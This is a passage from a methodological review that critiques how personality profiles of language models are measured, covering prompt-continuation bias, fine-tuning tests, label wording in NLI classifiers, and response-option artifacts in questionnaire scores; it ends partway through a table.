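### How continuing a statement could create a profile

A base model prompted with "I get stressed out easily" will tend to continue with something that fits, such as an account of a stressful week, and the classifier will give that text a low score for emotional stability. After "I am relaxed most of the time", the same model will tend to write something calm and get a high score. If the model only follows the prompt, its average score will depend on how many of the statements describe each end of the trait.

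The questionnaire has an uneven mix of statements describing the high and low ends of a trait. The imbalance is greatest for emotional stability, where eight of the ten statements describe stress, worry, irritation or low mood. The table shows the results for a hypothetical model with no tendencies of its own, which scores 4 after every high-end statement and 2 after every low-end one.

| Trait | High-end statements | Low-end statements | Mean score | Median score |
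|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 5 | 5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Agreeableness | 6 | 4 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| Conscientiousness | 6 | 4 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| Emotional stability | 2 | 8 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Openness | 7 | 3 | 3.4 | 4.0 |

Continuing a statement in the same spirit has the same effect as agreeing with it, so the means follow the pattern of a respondent who ticks "Very Accurate" fifty times. Using the median strengthens this pattern, because a six-to-four majority is enough to decide the median. Real replies vary more than these, which would weaken the effect.

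The published profiles partly fit this explanation. Emotional stability is the lowest trait for GPT-3, Transformer-XL and XLNet. Transformer-XL's five traits follow the predicted order, with openness first, then conscientiousness and agreeableness, then extraversion and emotional stability. The correlation between the trait medians and the number of high-end statements is 0.82 for GPT-3, 0.87 for both Transformer-XL and XLNet, and −0.06 for GPT-2. But these correlations depend heavily on emotional stability. Without that trait, only Transformer-XL's scores rise with the number of high-end statements.

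Karra and colleagues' results for training data count against another explanation, that the classifier gives almost any text a low score for emotional stability. They scored four collections of text with the same classifier, and emotional stability was not the lowest trait in any of them. In Wikitext-103, the collection of Wikipedia articles used to train Transformer-XL, extraversion was the highest trait and conscientiousness the lowest. In Transformer-XL's own profile, conscientiousness is second highest and extraversion second lowest. Something other than the training text must have changed the order, and the prompts are the obvious candidate.

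Following the prompt cannot be the whole story, because most scores are above 3, including Transformer-XL's 3.36 for emotional stability. A slightly richer model allows for an underlying level t and a pull e towards the prompt. Replies to high-end statements then average t + e and replies to low-end statements t − e. With h high-end and l low-end statements, the overall mean is

t + e × (h − l) / (h + l).

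With t = 3.7 and e = 0.7 for every trait, the means are 3.28 for emotional stability, 3.70 for extraversion, 3.84 for agreeableness and conscientiousness, and 3.98 for openness. Transformer-XL's published medians, in the same order, are 3.36, 3.43, 3.86, 3.96 and 4.02. The match is weak evidence because t and e were chosen to fit these five scores, but a model with identical levels on all five traits could have produced a similar profile.

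Caron and Srivastava found direct evidence that GPT-2 follows such statements. They put one completed questionnaire item, such as "I am never the life of the party", in front of the others for the same trait. The change in GPT-2's trait score correlated at 0.54 with the change that the added item implied. The correlation was still 0.40 after they corrected for the possibility that GPT-2 had simply copied a word like "never" when the same item came up again. The items that pointed most strongly to a low score reduced it by an average of 7.3 points out of 40, while those that pointed most strongly to a high score raised it by only 1.6. GPT-2 chose adverbs and did not write replies, so the size of the effect may be different in free text.

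In newer models that choose from numbered options, a related bias accounts for most of the differences between profiles. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave a 300-item questionnaire to 56 instruction-tuned models. For each trait, they compared each model's average answer to ordinary items with its average for reverse-keyed items, before reversing the scores. People who agree with one kind tend to disagree with the other, so the correlation across nearly 21,000 human respondents was between −0.69 and −0.82, depending on the trait. Across models, it was between +0.61 and +0.81. A model that gave high numbers to "I worry about things" also tended to give high numbers to "I keep my cool".

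Meyer and colleagues attribute 81–90% of the variation between models to this preference for one end of the scale, compared with 9–16% of the variation between people. The preference can be for agreeing or for disagreeing, whereas a model that continues a statement nearly always agrees with it. Both tendencies affect profiles in the same way. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's apparent traits shift with the mix of items and that a researcher can manufacture a profile by choosing the items. More capable models had less of this bias but still had some.

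Free replies from a chat model may differ from either case. A chat model that receives "I get stressed out easily" is likely to treat it as a message from a worried user and offer help, which a classifier could score as agreeable and calm. The prompt would then raise the score for emotional stability rather than lower it.

A researcher can test this explanation by averaging the replies to high-end and low-end statements separately. Half the difference between the two averages estimates e, the pull of the prompt, and their midpoint estimates t without any effect from the uneven counts. Pairing each statement with a rewritten version that describes the opposite end of the trait would make the test even cleaner. If the midpoints are nearly the same for all traits and models, the original profiles came mostly from the questionnaire.

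### Fine-tuning as a test of the scores

Karra and colleagues also tried to change GPT-2's personality by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a smaller dataset, to show that developers could adjust a model's traits. Their experiment also tests whether the personality scores are valid, because training on text by very agreeable people should raise a valid agreeableness score more than the scores for other traits.

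The training text came from a 2019 competition of the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), in which entrants predicted people's Big Five scores from their written answers to workplace scenarios. For each trait, Karra and colleagues trained a separate copy of GPT-2 on the answers of people who scored above 4 out of 5. The table shows how much each median changed from the original GPT-2's, with the change in the trait that the training was meant to raise in bold.

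| Trained on writers high in | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Emotional stability | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | **−0.08** | +0.23 | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.45 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.11 | **+0.08** | +0.32 | +0.11 | +0.40 |
| Extraversion | −0.14 | −0.03 | **+0.32** | +0.12 | +0.34 |
| Emotional stability | −0.32 | −0.05 | +0.08 | **+0.08** | +0.30 |
| Openness | −0.08 | +0.32 | +0.56 | +0.27 | **+0.50** |

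The intended trait did not rise the most in any of the five runs. Training on agreeable writers lowered agreeableness from 3.41 to 3.33. Training on open writers raised openness to 3.47, but extraversion rose further, to 3.63. The copy trained on emotionally stable writers ended with the lowest emotional stability of the five. Karra and colleagues list agreeableness among the traits with a notable improvement, even though it fell in their results. They do acknowledge that the training also changed other traits.

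In all five copies, openness, the lowest trait at the start, rose, and agreeableness, the highest, fell. The gap between the highest and lowest traits narrowed from 0.44 points before training to between 0.13 and 0.30 afterwards. The training may have taught GPT-2 to write workplace answers whatever the prompt, which would make its replies depend less on the questionnaire statements and flatten the profile. Training another copy on answers from all the writers, without selecting for any trait, would show how much of the change comes from the workplace material alone.

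A second version of the experiment produced even less control. The team trained GPT-2 to sort the answers into high and low on a trait, tried five different cut-offs between the two groups, and then used the altered model to write. The intended trait rose in only 9 of 25 runs (five traits at five cut-offs each). With openness as the target, all five trait scores stayed within 0.13 points of each other at every cut-off, while moving together between about 2.8 and 3.3. Scores that move together show no discriminant validity. But this version is a weak test of the classifier, because learning to tell open writers from others does not teach a model to write like either group, and the sorting task may have damaged its ability to write at all.

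The fine-tuning may also have failed in the main version of the experiment. If the selected answers contained few signs of the trait, GPT-2 could not learn it from them, and even a perfect classifier would have found no specific change. The competition results make this plausible. Thompson, Koenig and Liu report in *Data and Code for the 2019 SIOP Machine Learning Competition* that the winning system had a labelled training set of 1,088 writers, yet its predictions had an average correlation of 0.26 with the writers' questionnaire scores, which corresponds to about 7% of the variance.

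Selecting writers who scored above 4 was also a weak filter for some traits. *Natural Language Processing Using the 2019 SIOP Machine Learning Competition Data*, a tutorial on the dataset, gives a mean conscientiousness score above 4.4, so the "highly conscientious" group probably included most of the writers. The tutorial reaches an average correlation of 0.23 using little more than how positive or negative the answers sound. If the high scorers' answers mainly share a positive tone, training GPT-2 on them would make it sound more positive in general, and several trait scores could rise together even if the classifier worked correctly.

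The experiment therefore doesn't show that the classifier is invalid, but it leaves Karra and colleagues with no evidence that their scores respond to the right trait, because no other part of the study could have provided any.

Human readers could settle which part failed by comparing replies from the original GPT-2 and a fine-tuned copy, without knowing which was which, and judging which were more agreeable. If they noticed a clear difference that the scores missed, the classifier would have failed, and if they saw no difference, the fine-tuning would not have worked. Karra and colleagues report no human check of the scores, either here or for the original profiles.

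An early critique, *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?*, points to the same gap. It objects that a second model adds its own biases to the result and that no test confirms the conversion from probabilities to the 1-to-5 scale. Both points are fair, although the critique describes the method wrongly. It says the classifier compared questionnaire items with answer options, and it faults the study for not testing the effect of option order. The classifier scored free text, so there were no options to put in order.

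Later work shows that a human check is feasible. *Can LLMs Express Personality Across Cultures?* (2025) also scores free replies from 1 to 5 by measuring how similar each reply is to a set of predefined answers. To validate the scores, human annotators matched the replies to the same answers. This kind of check tests only whether the score fits the reply. An annotator can confirm that a reply sounds anxious without knowing that the prompt was "I worry about things", so the effect of the prompts must be tested separately.

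## How the wording of labels changes the score

Changing the wording of a label can change what the score measures. An entailment classifier gets only a label inside a template, so the meaning the NLI model has learned for the label's words serves as the definition of the trait. A person hired to rate replies for openness would normally get a manual with a definition, examples and advice on doubtful cases.

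### Trait names and plain descriptions

Some trait names have a technical meaning that differs from the everyday one. In personality psychology, "openness" includes curiosity and imagination, but an "open" person in ordinary English is frank about their feelings. NLI models learn mostly from ordinary sentences, so they may well pick up the everyday meaning. A reply that confesses a secret could then score higher for openness than one about learning Finnish for fun.

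Karra and colleagues used the trait names as labels, although their paper also contains plain descriptions, such as "inventive and curious" for open people. Using such descriptions as labels seems the obvious solution, but results from other tasks suggest that longer descriptions may not help. In *EpiLens* (2026), which describes a system for sorting epidemiology papers, an NLI model did worse on most tasks when one-sentence definitions replaced the label names. Ma and colleagues saw no real improvement from dictionary definitions in preliminary tests of a BERT model without NLI training.

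Labels with more adjectives may score lower because each adjective is another condition the text must meet. A text entails "inventive and curious" only if it shows both qualities. A single adjective such as "curious" avoids the problem but covers only part of the trait.

### Choosing the opposite

Under the competing-poles rule, the low-pole label affects the score as much as the high-pole label does. The table compares the labels Karra and colleagues used with their own descriptions of the low poles.

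| High-pole label | Low-pole label | Description of the low pole |
|---|---|---|
| extraversion | introversion | reserved and solitary |
| agreeableness | antagonism | unreliable, complicated, meager and boastful |
| conscientiousness | disinhibition | sloppy and careless |
| emotional stability | neuroticism | sensitive and nervous |
| openness | closeness | dogmatic and cautious |

"Closeness" usually means intimacy or nearness. Karra and colleagues presumably meant "closedness", or being closed to new ideas. With their label, a reply about a close friendship can lower the openness score even if nothing in it is dogmatic or cautious.

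"Disinhibition", the label for low conscientiousness, is a clinical word for a lack of restraint, which is different from being sloppy. People can have either trait without the other. With this label, a story about a wild party can lower the conscientiousness score while it raises extraversion. "Antagonism", the label for low agreeableness, is much stronger than a lack of warmth. Few replies are openly hostile, so the label rarely applies, which may raise agreeableness scores. The paper's list of labels misspells the word as "antoganism", and if the classifier received that spelling, we don't know how it interpreted the label.

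An example with made-up logits shows how much the choice of labels can change the score. Two subject models, A and B, write two replies each, and the competing-poles rule scores every reply with two label pairs.

| Reply | "Openness" minus "closeness" | Score | "Curiosity" minus "closed-mindedness" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: inventing strange recipes with close friends | −1 | 2.08 | 3 | 4.81 |
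| A: exploring an unfamiliar country with a sister | 0 | 3.00 | 2 | 4.52 |
| **Mean for A** | | **2.54** | | **4.67** |
| B: cooking the same dish alone every night | 1 | 3.92 | −1 | 2.08 |
| B: going alone to the same hotel every summer | 0.5 | 3.49 | −2 | 1.48 |
| **Mean for B** | | **3.71** | | **1.78** |

Switching from the first pair of labels to the second changes which model scores as more open, from B to A. Mentions of friends and a sister raise the logit for "closeness", which lowers A's score by more than a point. Karra and colleagues report no results for alternative labels, so the size of this effect in their openness scores is unknown.

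### Templates and negation

The template determines whether the label describes the text, as in "This response is characterized by neuroticism," or the person who wrote it, as in "The writer is neurotic." The two templates could reasonably produce different scores when a chat model calmly helps an anxious user, because its reply may be full of words about worry.

In *Analysis of Socially Unacceptable Discourse with Zero-shot Learning* (2024), changing the verb in the template moved the average F1 score by about 20 points in either direction. The study's four NLI models needed three different templates between them to reach their best results, so a template that suits one model may not suit another. Good templates are also hard to recognise by reading them. *EpiLens* tried a template written for its task, but the classifier still missed the category the change was meant to recover and assigned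 other labels too often.

There are reasons to avoid negated labels, such as "not extraverted", for the low pole of a trait. In the study of unacceptable discourse, classification was clearly worse when the label for harmless texts was "neither", the name used in the datasets, than when it was "neutral speech". "Neither" is not quite a negated trait, but the result suggests that a label needs content of its own and cannot just exclude the alternatives. A hypothesis with "not extraverted" also contains the word "extraverted", so if the NLI model mainly matches related words, a reply about parties could raise the entailment logits of both poles.

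### The number of labels

In single-label mode, adding a label lowers the probability of every other label. Suppose a reply has an entailment logit of 2 for "extraversion" and 0 for "introversion", which gives a score of 4.52. If a researcher adds a third label, "neither", with a logit of 1, the probability of "extraversion" falls from 0.88 to 0.67 and the score falls to 3.66.

Unequal numbers of labels bias the score toward the pole with more labels. If the high pole has "sociable" and "outgoing" and the low pole has only "reserved", a reply with equal logits for all three gets a two-thirds probability of being extraverted and scores 3.67 instead of 3. Researchers therefore need to use the same number of labels for each pole or average within each pole before comparing them.

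### How much NLI models depend on individual words

Label wording would matter less if NLI models reliably understood whole sentences. Ma and colleagues tested whether they do, using six classification datasets. Three came from Yin and colleagues and cover Yahoo topics, emotions and emergency situations. The other three cover news topics, film reviews and voice assistant commands. The models were versions of BERT trained on three NLI datasets, RTE, FEVER and MNLI.

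Ma and colleagues also tried BERT without any NLI training. BERT's original training had taught it to predict whether one sentence follows another, and they used that prediction in place of entailment. The table shows the version that put the label sentence before the text. The numbers are percentages of correct answers, except for emotions and situations, where they are F1 scores.

| System | Yahoo topics | News topics | Film reviews | Voice commands | Emotions | Situations |
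|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest label | 10.0 | 25.0 | 50.9 | 17.7 | 5.9 | 11.0 |
| BERT trained on RTE | 43.8 | 56.7 | 52.5 | 56.4 | 12.6 | 37.2 |
| BERT trained on FEVER | 40.1 | 78.3 | 71.7 | 69.4 | 24.7 | 21.0 |
| BERT trained on MNLI | 37.9 | 72.4 | 67.5 | 77.6 | 22.3 | 15.4 |
| BERT without NLI training | 53.1 | 78.3 | 79.7 | 81.3 | 16.1 | 19.9 |

No NLI dataset was best for every task. The RTE model did best on situations, mostly because it handled the common "none" label well, but scored 22 points below the FEVER model on news. BERT without NLI training equalled or beat all three NLI models on the four tasks with concrete labels or obvious sentiment. NLI training helped only with emotions and situations, whose labels are the most abstract and so the closest to personality traits, but Ma and colleagues call every system's results on those two tasks "pathetically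 disappointing".

Chance in training affected the score too. The five MNLI-trained BERT models that varied so much on the Yahoo topics also ranged from 50.0% to 77.7% on news. The team narrowed the range to between 69.6% and 77.4% by tuning the training settings, but this required labelled articles on other topics.

In the word-shuffling test, the MNLI model's accuracy fell by 6.4 points on film reviews but rose by 2.7 points on news and 1.6 on Yahoo topics. This is not a concern for topic classification, since shuffled words about football still show that the topic is football. Personality depends more on word order. For example, "I love parties and hate being alone" and "I hate parties and love being alone" contain the same words but describe opposite preferences.

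With the labels "great" and "terrible", all three NLI models tended to classify negative film reviews as positive. Ma and colleagues point out that "great" is much more common than "terrible" in the NLI training data. A similar bias toward the more common word in a pair of trait labels could raise or lower every language model's score. The FEVER model also misclassified a request to rate a book because the request contained the word "zero". Replacing "zero" with other numbers corrected the answer.

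Ma and colleagues tried three training methods designed to reduce reliance on word overlap, but none solved the problem. All three raised the score on a standard test of that weakness, from 53.0% to between 64.5% and 67.3%, but each lowered accuracy on both topic datasets. The score for situations rose from 14.5 to at most 23.5. Karra and colleagues cite Ma and colleagues' paper for the "satisfactory performance" of entailment classifiers, although Ma and colleagues question whether the approach is feasible at all.

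In later work, *LIME*, Park and Lee (2022) conclude that training a second classifier on labels from the first greatly reduces the robustness problem. They used a larger model, BART, to label four collections of text, then trained a new BERT classifier on the labels BART assigned with the highest confidence. The F1 score rose from 68.0 to 79.7 on discussion topics, from 79.9 to 87.2 on news and from 80.1 to 92.2 on Wikipedia topics. On restaurant reviews, where BART already scored 94.8, it rose by only 0.4.

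The method can make inconsistent decisions more consistent, but it can't correct a label with the wrong meaning. If BART classifies text about intimacy as "closeness", the new classifier will learn to recognise intimacy. Good results on reviews don't show that the method works for personality, since "It was good" and "It was bad" are much clearer labels than the names of personality traits.

### Intensity words and the EMPALC method

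In *Assessment and Manipulation of Latent Constructs in Pre-trained Language Models*, Reuben, Slobodin and colleagues (2024) systematically varied individual words. Their method, EMPALC, measures the NLI model itself rather than replies from another model, but the results show how single words affect entailment. They turned questions from questionnaires on anxiety, depression and sense of coherence (the feeling that life is understandable, manageable and meaningful) into 1,408 NLI prompts and ran them on 88 models. Fourteen were existing NLI models, and the team trained the other 74 for NLI from popular base models.

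One question is "Has it happened that people whom you counted on disappointed you?" Reuben and colleagues turned it into an NLI prompt with the premise "People whom I counted on failed me" and the hypothesis "It often happened to me". The premise doesn't say how often this happened, so they reason that a pessimistic model will infer frequent disappointment from a single case. They replaced "failed" with two similar words and three opposites, including "helped", and "often" with seven other frequency words.

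The table shows one model's entailment probabilities for two of the six verbs, before and after a correction that the team calls two-way normalisation.

| Frequency word | "Failed", raw | "Helped", raw | "Failed", normalised | "Helped", normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.1226 | 0.1261 |
| very rarely | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.1237 | 0.1255 |
| rarely | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.1233 | 0.1258 |
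| seldom | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.1234 | 0.1257 |
| frequently | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.1250 | 0.1274 |
| often | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.1228 | 0.1271 |
| very frequently | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.1293 | 0.1220 |
| always | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.1300 | 0.1204 |

"Often" gets a high probability with both "failed" and "helped", so the result for "failed" alone doesn't show that the model is pessimistic. Intensity words also have a large effect. With "helped", changing "frequently" to "very frequently" lowers the probability from 0.87 to 0.29. A personality label with an intensity word, such as "a high level of openness", may therefore get a much lower score than "openness" alone. If only one pole has such a word, the score will shift towards the other.

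Two-way normalisation is meant to remove the general effect of each word. It has two steps:

1. For each frequency word, a softmax across the six verbs turns their probabilities into shares. With "often", "failed" gets a share of 0.169 and "helped" 0.175, both close to the equal share of 0.167. With "always", "failed" gets 0.225 and "helped" 0.121.
2. For each verb, a second softmax across the eight frequency words makes their values add up to 1. For "failed", "often" ends at 0.1228 and "always" at 0.1300.

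The question's score is then a weighted average of these values, with a weight for each frequency level. The average includes only "failed" and the two verbs with a similar meaning. The opposites still affect the score through the first step, so replacing "helped" with another opposite could change the score.

All the normalised values are close to 0.125, the value each option would get if all eight scored equally. The procedure guarantees this because it applies softmax to probabilities, which is also the problem with the separate-poles rule. Even if a model gave only probabilities of 0 and 1, the normalised values for six verbs and eight frequency words would stay between 0.097 and 0.159.

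Some signal remains, since "always" has the highest value for "failed" and the lowest for "helped", which fits a pessimistic reading. But the gap between the two, 0.62 in the raw scores, is now less than 0.01. The four words for frequent events together get 50.7% of the total with "failed" and 49.7% with "helped". For "failed", "often" even scores below "very rarely".

Small differences can still be useful because the models give the same output every time and the team rescaled the scores across all 88 models before comparing them. Rescaling makes the differences visible, but it enlarges the effects of tone and accidental word associations as much as any effect of anxiety.

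### Did EMPALC measure anxiety and depression?

Reuben and colleagues did more validation than most researchers in this area. Cronbach's alpha was 0.71 for anxiety and 0.92 for both depression and sense of coherence. The normalised values also separated words with the original meaning from their opposites. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average separation was between 0.79 and 0.91, although for one model it was only 0.04 on the depression questionnaire.

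Across the 88 models, anxiety and depression scores correlated at 0.77. Sense of coherence correlated at −0.75 with anxiety and −0.85 with depression. These correlations have the same signs as in people. They would also appear if all three scores measured how readily a model accepts gloomy statements.

Reuben and colleagues address this possibility in the 2025 version of their paper. They compared the sentiment of the prompts with their entailment probabilities and found correlations of 0.71 for anxiety and 0.41 for depression. They argue that symptoms naturally sound negative, and that the difference between the two correlations shows that the questionnaires measure different things. The second argument is weak, because two questionnaires can contain different amounts of emotional language and still measure the same general negativity.

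A training experiment provides better evidence that the scores respond to relevant training text. The team trained seven models further on 200 sentences expressing a depressed mood. On the rescaled scores, depression rose from −0.37 to 0.30, anxiety rose from 0.06 to 0.37, and sense of coherence fell from 0.30 to −0.51. Training on sentences expressing a high sense of coherence moved all three scores the other way.

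To rule out an effect of negative tone alone, the team also trained the models on hate speech. None of the changes was statistically significant, but sense of coherence fell from 0.81 to 0.16 (p = 0.06), almost as far as after the depressed sentences. With only seven models, the lack of significance is no reason to dismiss a change that large. It is therefore unclear how much of the measurement reflects general negativity. Reuben and colleagues leave testing the Big Five to future work.

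### Recent experiments with generative models

Language-model raters can receive a full definition, but their results still depend on its wording. *Empirical Prompt Engineering for Construct Identification with Large Language Models* (Anglin, Milan and colleagues, 2025) tested three psychological concepts. Gratitude was the easiest. The other two were positive meaning making (finding something good in a bad experience) and negative core beliefs (sweeping negative judgments about oneself, other people or the world).

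For each concept, the team generated 50 prompts by combining different definitions, instructions and rules for doubtful cases. They picked the best and worst prompts on one set of texts and compared them on another. The table shows their F1 scores on the second set, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the prompts included no examples.

| Concept | GPT-5.4, worst prompt | GPT-5.4, best prompt | Llama 3.3, worst prompt | Llama 3.3, best prompt |
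|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Positive meaning making | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Negative core beliefs | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.74 |

GPT-5.4's score for negative core beliefs varied by 0.28 across prompts, even though all the prompts were reasonable descriptions of the same concept. Plainer names did not help, since "negative core beliefs" worked better than "general negative beliefs", and "meaning making" worked better than "positive benefit". A large generative model may have learned technical terms that a small NLI model has not.

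The team also looked at 71 individual parts of the prompts. Most parts increased either sensitivity (the share of real cases the model found) or precision (the share of its positive labels that were correct). A gain in one usually came with a similar loss in the other. Only three parts improved both, and by just 0.01.

Two equally accurate wordings of a label can produce different averages in a profile. One rule, which excluded negative statements about particular people, lowered sensitivity by 0.13 and raised precision by 0.11. If a quarter of all texts express a negative core belief, and a prompt without the rule has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a precision of 0.70, it will label 32% of the texts as expressing such a belief. With the rule, the share falls to 24%, while F1 stays at 0.79.

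In a study of the Big Five, small language models said a trait was present more often when the prompt described it at length. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Reading or Misreading?*, asked models whether a trait was present in texts by human writers. A short prompt contained little more than the trait's name, while a longer one added a description, typical characteristics and lists of adjectives. With the longer prompt, four small open-weight models almost always correctly classified more of the texts labelled as showing the trait and fewer of the others.

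The longer prompt may explain the shift because, as printed, it lists detailed characteristics only for the answer "present" and gives just a list of adjectives for "absent". Phi-3 gave no usable answer for more than 80% of the essays with the short prompt, but answered all of them with the longer one. But across both prompts, only 13 of 135 experiments reached an F1 score of 0.5 for both answers.

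Telling a classifier what to count as evidence also has limited effect. In *LEX-EC*, Harbison and Goel (2026) told GPT-4o mini to judge extraversion from style and emotion instead of topics or personal background. Its explanations shifted towards style but still mentioned topics. When the researchers masked topical and demographic words in student introductions, the link between predicted and self-reported extraversion weakened, so the model's labels had rested partly on what students wrote about.

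### Averaging over several wordings

One remedy is to average the results from several wordings. *English Prompts are Better for NLI-based Zero-Shot Emotion Classification than Target-Language Prompts* (2024) averages the entailment probability over six synonyms of each emotion label.

Averaging works well if the errors of the wordings are unrelated. If each of k wordings has an error with standard deviation s, and any two errors have a correlation of r, the average has an error of

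s × √((1 + (k − 1)r) / k).

If six wordings each have an error of 0.5 points, their average is off by about 0.20 points when the errors are unrelated and by 0.38 when they correlate at 0.5. Averaging does not reduce an error that all the wordings share.

In the constructed example, averaging the two label pairs gives model A 3.60 and model B 2.74, which ranks them correctly. But if three of four pairs shared the intimate meaning of "closeness" and produced the same scores, B would lead again, by 3.22 to 3.07.

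Automatically chosen synonyms can reduce accuracy. Yano, Takeoka and Oyamada (2024), in *Relevance, Diversity, and Exclusivity*, tested keywords for generative models used as classifiers. Choosing the words most similar to each label lowered OpenLLaMA's accuracy on film reviews from 74.7% to 50.9%, about the level of guessing. Opposites such as "great" and "terrible" appear in similar contexts, so a search for words similar to one can return words that fit the other. Requiring each label's keywords to differ from the other label's raised the accuracy of another model, OPT, from 56.0% to 68.6%. The poles of a trait are also opposites, so a person should check that each synonym fits only one of them.

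### Subtracting the score of an empty text

Another remedy is to measure the classifier's preference for a label when there is nothing to classify. The researcher runs both hypotheses with an empty premise and subtracts the result:

corrected difference = (e_H − e_L for the reply) − (e_H − e_L for the empty text).

Subtracting an empty text's logit difference from a reply's can correct a classifier's preference for familiar label words. If the empty text has the same logit difference as the earlier reply about the weather, that reply's score falls from 3.92 to 3.

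The method subtracts the same amount from every reply, so it can't remove a bias that depends on the content. Suppose an empty text favours "openness" over "closeness" by 0.5 in the constructed example. After the correction, model B still leads, by 3.24 to 2.12, because friends and sisters appear only in A's replies. When Yano and colleagues subtracted the score of an empty prompt, OpenLLaMA still favoured the keywords for "politics" in unrelated news articles. An empty text is also unlike anything in NLI training data, so it would be sensible to repeat the correction with a few bland sentences and see whether the result changes.

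### Fixing the wording in advance

If researchers can try many labels and report only one set, they can choose the profile they prefer. Fixing the wording before seeing any scores prevents this. *BTZSC* (2026), a comparison of zero-shot classifiers, takes its labels and templates from earlier work by Laurer and colleagues and uses them unchanged for every model. The comparison is fair in that every model gets the same wording, but the fixed template may suit some classifiers better than others. Fixing the wording also doesn't correct a badly chosen label. If Karra and colleagues had registered "closeness" in advance, they would still have measured the wrong thing.

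A researcher who has some hand-scored replies can test different wordings on them and choose the most accurate. Anglin and colleagues used about 250 labelled texts per concept to select their prompts, then tested the final prompts on separate texts, where F1 was between 0.85 and 0.92. Those prompts included labelled examples, so the classification was no longer zero-shot.

A researcher who has no hand-scored replies can still report how much the profile depends on the wording. *Mitigating Word Bias in Zero-shot Prompt-based Classifiers* (2023) lists six prompts and five pairs of label words for sentiment, for a total of 30 combinations. The same design for a personality trait would produce 30 scores for each subject model from the same replies. If one model scores higher than another in 28 of the 30 combinations, their order depends little on these wordings, but if it scores higher in only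 16, their order depends largely on which wording is used.

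## When the classifier answers the questionnaire itself

An NLI model may favour certain label words regardless of the text. The scores of free replies rarely reveal this preference, because nobody knows what those scores should be. It is easier to detect when the NLI model answers the questionnaire itself, because the scoring key determines which profile a fixed preference would produce, and readers can compare that profile with published results.

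### Questionnaire profiles of NLI models

Pellert and colleagues considered three ways to get questionnaire answers from a language model: filling in a hidden word, predicting the next word and zero-shot classification. They chose classification and treated a model's entailment probabilities for the response options as its answers.

They avoided generated text because a generative model's output can vary from run to run and depends on the order of the examples in the prompt. With closed models such as GPT-4, the provider may also filter answers or change the model without telling anyone. An open NLI model gives the same probabilities every time, so other researchers can repeat the analysis exactly. These are good reasons, but they concern only reliability and don't show that the scores are valid.

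The team gave the 44-item BFI and four other questionnaires to six English models, including BART, DeBERTa and DistilRoBERTa. The other four covered personal values, moral norms, beliefs about gender, and "dark" traits such as narcissism. The team also gave the BFI in German to three models.

The English BFI profiles were very similar. All six models scored high on agreeableness and extraversion and low on neuroticism, though DistilRoBERTa scored higher on openness than the others and DistilBART lower on conscientiousness. The German profiles differed more. Most models scored between 2 and 3 out of 5 on the dark traits. Pellert and colleagues describe the overall personality as balanced and well-adapted.

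The models' answers to the BFI must have depended on the items, because giving the same answer to every item could not have produced these profiles. Extraversion and neuroticism each have eight items on this questionnaire, three of them reverse-keyed, so any constant answer gives both traits the same score (3.5 for "agree strongly"). But a general tendency to accept pleasant statements and reject unpleasant ones would also produce high agreeableness, high extraversion and low neuroticism, just as general negativity could explain part of the EMPALC results.

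The results from the values questionnaire are more doubtful. Each item describes a person who holds some value, and the model chooses how similar it is to that person, on a scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". Most models scored low on most of the ten values, and one version of DeBERTa scored nearly the same on all ten. A model that preferred the low end of the scale regardless of the item would produce similar scores.

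The questionnaire also comes in a "he" version and a "she" version. Comparing their scores largely avoids this problem, because a preference for one option affects both versions equally and mostly cancels out. The differences were generally small. The largest was for DeBERTa, which scored noticeably higher on achievement with "he".

### What a single peak can show

Pellert and colleagues argue that the answers are consistent because the probabilities for each item had no obvious second peak, even though the input never specified that the options form a scale. A model's answers would be inconsistent if, for example, it assigned equal probability to "totally agree" and "totally disagree" for the same item.

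The argument rules out one kind of failure, but a classifier that always favors the same option also has a single peak on every item. The peak would be in the same place for "I worry about things" and "I remain calm under pressure", so testing for this requires comparing items. Pellert and colleagues call the result only first evidence of consistency and recommend further tests, including comparisons between related questionnaires.

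One member of the team later helped to run such an evaluation. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) examined tests of sexism, racism and morality and concluded that tests designed for people cannot be applied to language models without adaptation.

### BART in thirty languages

In *A Large Foundation Model for Assessing Spatially Distributed Personality Traits*, Bleiweiss (2024) gave BART a 120-item questionnaire in thirty languages and interpreted similarities between the languages as cultural. For each item, the program used each of five answers, from "Very Inaccurate" to "Very Accurate", as the premise and the item as the hypothesis, then kept the answer with the highest entailment probability. BART was therefore scoring, for example, whether "Moderately Accurate" entails "Jump into things without thinking", which is hardly a meaningful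 question even in English. Bleiweiss expected uneven results across languages because BART's training text was largely English.

The questionnaire has 24 items for each trait. *Measuring thirty facets of the Five Factor Model* (Johnson, 2014) lists the key for every item. For agreeableness, 17 items are reverse-keyed, compared with 13 for conscientiousness, 6 for extraversion, 7 for neuroticism and 12 for openness.

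Under the IPIP scoring rule, "Very Inaccurate" earns 1 point on an ordinary item and 5 on a reverse-keyed one. A respondent who gives this answer to every item therefore has an agreeableness score of

(17 × 5 + 7 × 1) / 24 = 3.83.

Bleiweiss reports exactly this score for Arabic, Danish, Finnish and Hebrew. The table shows the same calculation for all five traits and all five answers. The last column lists every language whose published trait scores match the whole row.

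| Answer to every item | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Openness | Languages with these scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very Inaccurate | 3.83 | 3.17 | 2.00 | 2.17 | 3.00 | Arabic, Danish, Finnish, Hebrew |
| Moderately Inaccurate | 3.42 | 3.08 | 2.50 | 2.58 | 3.00 | German, Icelandic, Italian, Norwegian |
| Neither | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | Estonian, French, Hungarian, Japanese, Korean, Thai |
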